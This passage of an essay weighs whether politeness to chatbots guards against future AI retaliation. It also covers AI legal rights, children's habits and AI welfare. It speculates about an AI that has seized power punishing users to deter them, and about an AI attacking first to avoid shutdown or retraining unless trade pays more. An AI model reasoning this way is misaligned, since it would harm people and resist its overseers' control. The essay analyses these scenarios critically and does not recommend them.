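Yudkowsky's first reply assumes that an AI would punish people only to gain something else by it. An AI that wanted revenge would want the harm itself, because it resented what people had done. Whether "please" would matter to it depends on what it resented. It seems more likely to resent insults than bluntness, since more than four-fifths of the Claude conversations in the Stanford logs were blunt, and an AI that resented bluntness would have a grievance in most of its chats.

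A future AI might also care less about how people asked than about what they asked for. Marks and colleagues worried about an assistant that resents doing menial work it never agreed to. Adding "please" doesn't change the work, and such an AI could even find it hypocritical, since it suggests a freedom to refuse that the assistant mostly doesn't have.

An AI interested in deterrence would punish people to influence what they or others do next. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, notes that a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even when carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. A threat can work without being carried out, and carrying it out is useful mainly because it makes later threats more credible.

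An AI that had just taken power might make an example of someone so that its threats were credible. But it would gain most by punishing people who disobeyed its current orders. Punishing people for old chats would give them less reason to cooperate, because they couldn't undo what they had typed. An amnesty would probably serve the AI better. Past politeness would matter only if the AI wanted a reputation for settling old scores, and rudeness does too little damage to make that an obvious aim.

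An AI that had to decide whom to hire, lend money to or trust with its own hardware might also use old chats to judge people's character. It would have a clear reason to do this even if it felt nothing. Someone who lost a job because of how they had spoken to a chatbot would be harmed just as much as if the AI had wanted revenge.

How much "please" would help him depends on how much it reveals:

odds after = odds before × P(conduct | considerate) / P(conduct | inconsiderate)

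Suppose that 60 percent of considerate people and 50 percent of inconsiderate people say "please" to chatbots. An AI that started at even odds would raise its estimate that a polite user is considerate from 50 to 55 percent. Suppose also that 1 percent of considerate people and 10 percent of inconsiderate people abuse chatbots. The estimate for an abusive user would fall from 50 to 9 percent. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern is plausible, because many people of both kinds say "please" while few are abusive.

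The word "please" becomes even less informative if inconsiderate people start saying it to protect themselves, because it no longer distinguishes them from anyone else. Tom's emails to his colleagues would be better evidence of his character anyway, and an AI that could get his chats might well have those too.

Judging character seems the most plausible of these motives, since it doesn't require resentment, an unusual decision theory, or an AI takeover. An employer could already have a language model read its employees' work chats to judge their character.

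### Legal rights and good manners

How one person speaks to a chatbot is a separate question from how society treats AI systems. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, would reduce conflict with humans. If an AI has its own goals and people can turn it off or retrain it at will, it has little to lose by attacking first. People know this, so they have a reason to act first too. If the AI could own property and rely on contracts, both sides could gain from trade and would lose that gain if they fought.

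In simplified form, the AI does better by keeping the peace if

T > A

where T is what it expects from continued trade and A is what it expects from an attack. Legal rights raise T, because they let the AI keep what it earns. Tom's "please" changes neither T nor A. An AI that could gain by attacking would gain just as much if he had been polite.

Manners also lack two features that make rights useful in this argument. A court can enforce a contract, but nobody can hold Tom to his courtesy. By making conflict less likely, rights would protect everyone, including people who had sworn at chatbots, whereas precautionary politeness is supposed to protect only the polite.

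A defender could answer that politeness helps AI systems gain rights. People who are used to speaking respectfully to AI systems may be more willing to support laws that protect them, just as diplomats usually observe courtesies long before their governments sign a treaty. Polite chats might also show later models that people are willing to cooperate.

This is possible, but courtesy would then be a contribution to a public good. If enough other people were polite, Tom would benefit from the peace even if he were rude, and if they weren't, his own politeness would hardly help. Courtesy might also make people feel they had done their part, which would leave the law as it is.

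The argument for rights works best while an AI needs something people can offer in trade. A much stronger AI might be able to take what it wanted, and would then have even less reason to care about manners.

### Courtesy without fear

The most common argument for being polite to a chatbot concerns how people treat each other. Arnet traces a version of it to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that only rational beings such as humans deserve moral consideration for their own sake, but that people owe it to themselves to treat animals well, because someone who ignores an animal's pain can more easily become callous towards humans. Arnet thinks the same concern applies to chatbots, because they superficially resemble people.

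Turkle has a similar worry about habits. "We have to protect ourselves," she told Scientific American, "because we're the ones that have to form relationships with real people." According to the magazine, some parents have complained that children who are used to barking commands at Siri and Alexa have become less respectful. In 2018 Google added a "Pretty Please" feature to its voice assistant to encourage children to ask politely.

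There is limited evidence that such habits carry over. Ying Xu, a Harvard researcher quoted by Emhail, says there is some evidence that children pick up ways of speaking from AI and may repeat them, but it is unclear whether this is playful imitation or a lasting change. She also found that children as young as four know they are talking to a machine. If children can tell machines from people, being curt with a chatbot wouldn't necessarily make them curt with people.

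Courtesy could blur that distinction. Jurkiewicz objects to manners for this reason, arguing that people will attribute human qualities to AI that it doesn't have. Xu sees a similar risk in the polite mode on Amazon's Echo devices for children, which may thank a child for asking nicely, but she thinks it could also help teach manners. Arnet raises the objection against his own argument, noting that some people have already become lost in delusional relationships with ChatGPT. This risk is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a friend, but a brief "please" seems unlikely to do much harm.

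A stronger reason for courtesy is that the chatbot may be a person. Autumn Edwards, a communication researcher at Western Michigan University, told Scientific American that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots, because customers expect less from a machine. Some of these workers have reported severe psychological effects from what customers say to them. Human reviewers also read some real chatbot conversations later. Being polite just in case is sensible here, because these people exist and insults can hurt them. The objection is that someone who asks a well-known chatbot to correct a sentence is very unlikely to be talking to a hidden worker, and a reviewer is unlikely to care about a missing "please".

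The AI system itself might also be capable of being harmed. This reason has the same form as the insurance argument. Courtesy is worthwhile if

q × h > c

where q is the chance that the system can be harmed and h is the harm that courtesy prevents, measured on the same scale as the cost. But it doesn't depend on any of the three links. If an insult hurts a system now, it makes no difference whether anyone keeps a record of it or whether a later AI finds out.

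Arnet's doubts about current chatbots imply a very low q. He cites experts who say these systems aren't conscious and can't suffer, though he acknowledges that the debate about AI consciousness is complex. Even someone who assigns q a higher value must show that courtesy makes h positive, and nobody knows what would be good or bad for such a system. For example, a separate "thank you" makes the model process the whole conversation again, and if that were unpleasant for it, not sending the message would be kinder.

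If Claude Opus 4's apparent distress at harmful requests is any guide, someone who wants to avoid harming an AI system has more reason to think about what they ask it to do than about whether they say "please".
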